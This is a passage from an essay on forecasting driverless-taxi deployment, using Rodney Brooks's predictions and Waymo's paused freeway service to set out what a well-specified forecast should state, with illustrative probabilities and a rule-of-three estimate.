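Most of his dates are only lower limits, a weakness that favours pessimists, because a prediction of "not before 2028" is correct even if the thing never happens. For a few predictions he also gives a latest date, such as 2040 for widely available robot hands with real dexterity, and these are much easier to get wrong.

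The stages of deployment can also differ from those in the forecast. Waymo never limited its riders to fixed stops, as a bus service would. Brooks's ten-city stage required that people also drive the same cars at other times, because he thought of driverless taxis partly as a second use for private cars. Without that condition, his timing was good, since Waymo passed ten metropolitan areas in 2026, soon after his earliest date.

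### What a deployment forecast should state

Driverless freeway rides in the United States are a good test, because Waymo offered them for months and then stopped. "Will robotaxis use freeways by 2028?" is a poor question, since they already have. A useful forecast would state:

- **The use and the operating domain.** Paid rides for the public on freeways, including at night and past construction zones, in a stated number of metropolitan areas.
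- **The people involved.** Nobody in the car except passengers, and remote staff who may advise the car but not drive it. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money, so the forecast should set a limit on that rate if companies publish it.
- **The required success rate.** For example, no more than one entry into a closed lane per 10,000 freeway closures the cars meet.
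- **The scale and duration.** At least 10,000 rides a week for six months, so that a brief launch doesn't count.
- **The evidence that will settle it.** Company ride figures, federal recall reports and the orders of state regulators.
- **A probability and a date for each stage.** The stages could be a return to freeways in any state, a return in California, and service in ten areas.

Waymo's freeway rides could resume elsewhere well before they resume in California. Waymo chose to stop the rides outside California, so it can restart them once it has a fix it trusts, but in California it also has to convince the DMV. Its first pause lasted about two months, and the software update that ended it didn't work. A forecaster might reasonably give an 85% chance of freeway rides somewhere by the end of 2027, 65% for California and 25% for ten areas. These are judgements that someone who knew more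 about the new software could improve on.

The second stage may be slow. Waymo's cars had eleven incidents in closed lanes in 40 days. By the rule of three, the company would need about 109 days of the same amount of freeway driving without a single incident to show with 95% confidence that a new fix prevents at least nine in ten of them. It will probably do much less driving than that with specialists at the wheel. It could send test cars to look for closures, but the DMV would still have to decide whether the closures Waymo chose are as hard as the ones its cars would encounter at night with passengers on board.
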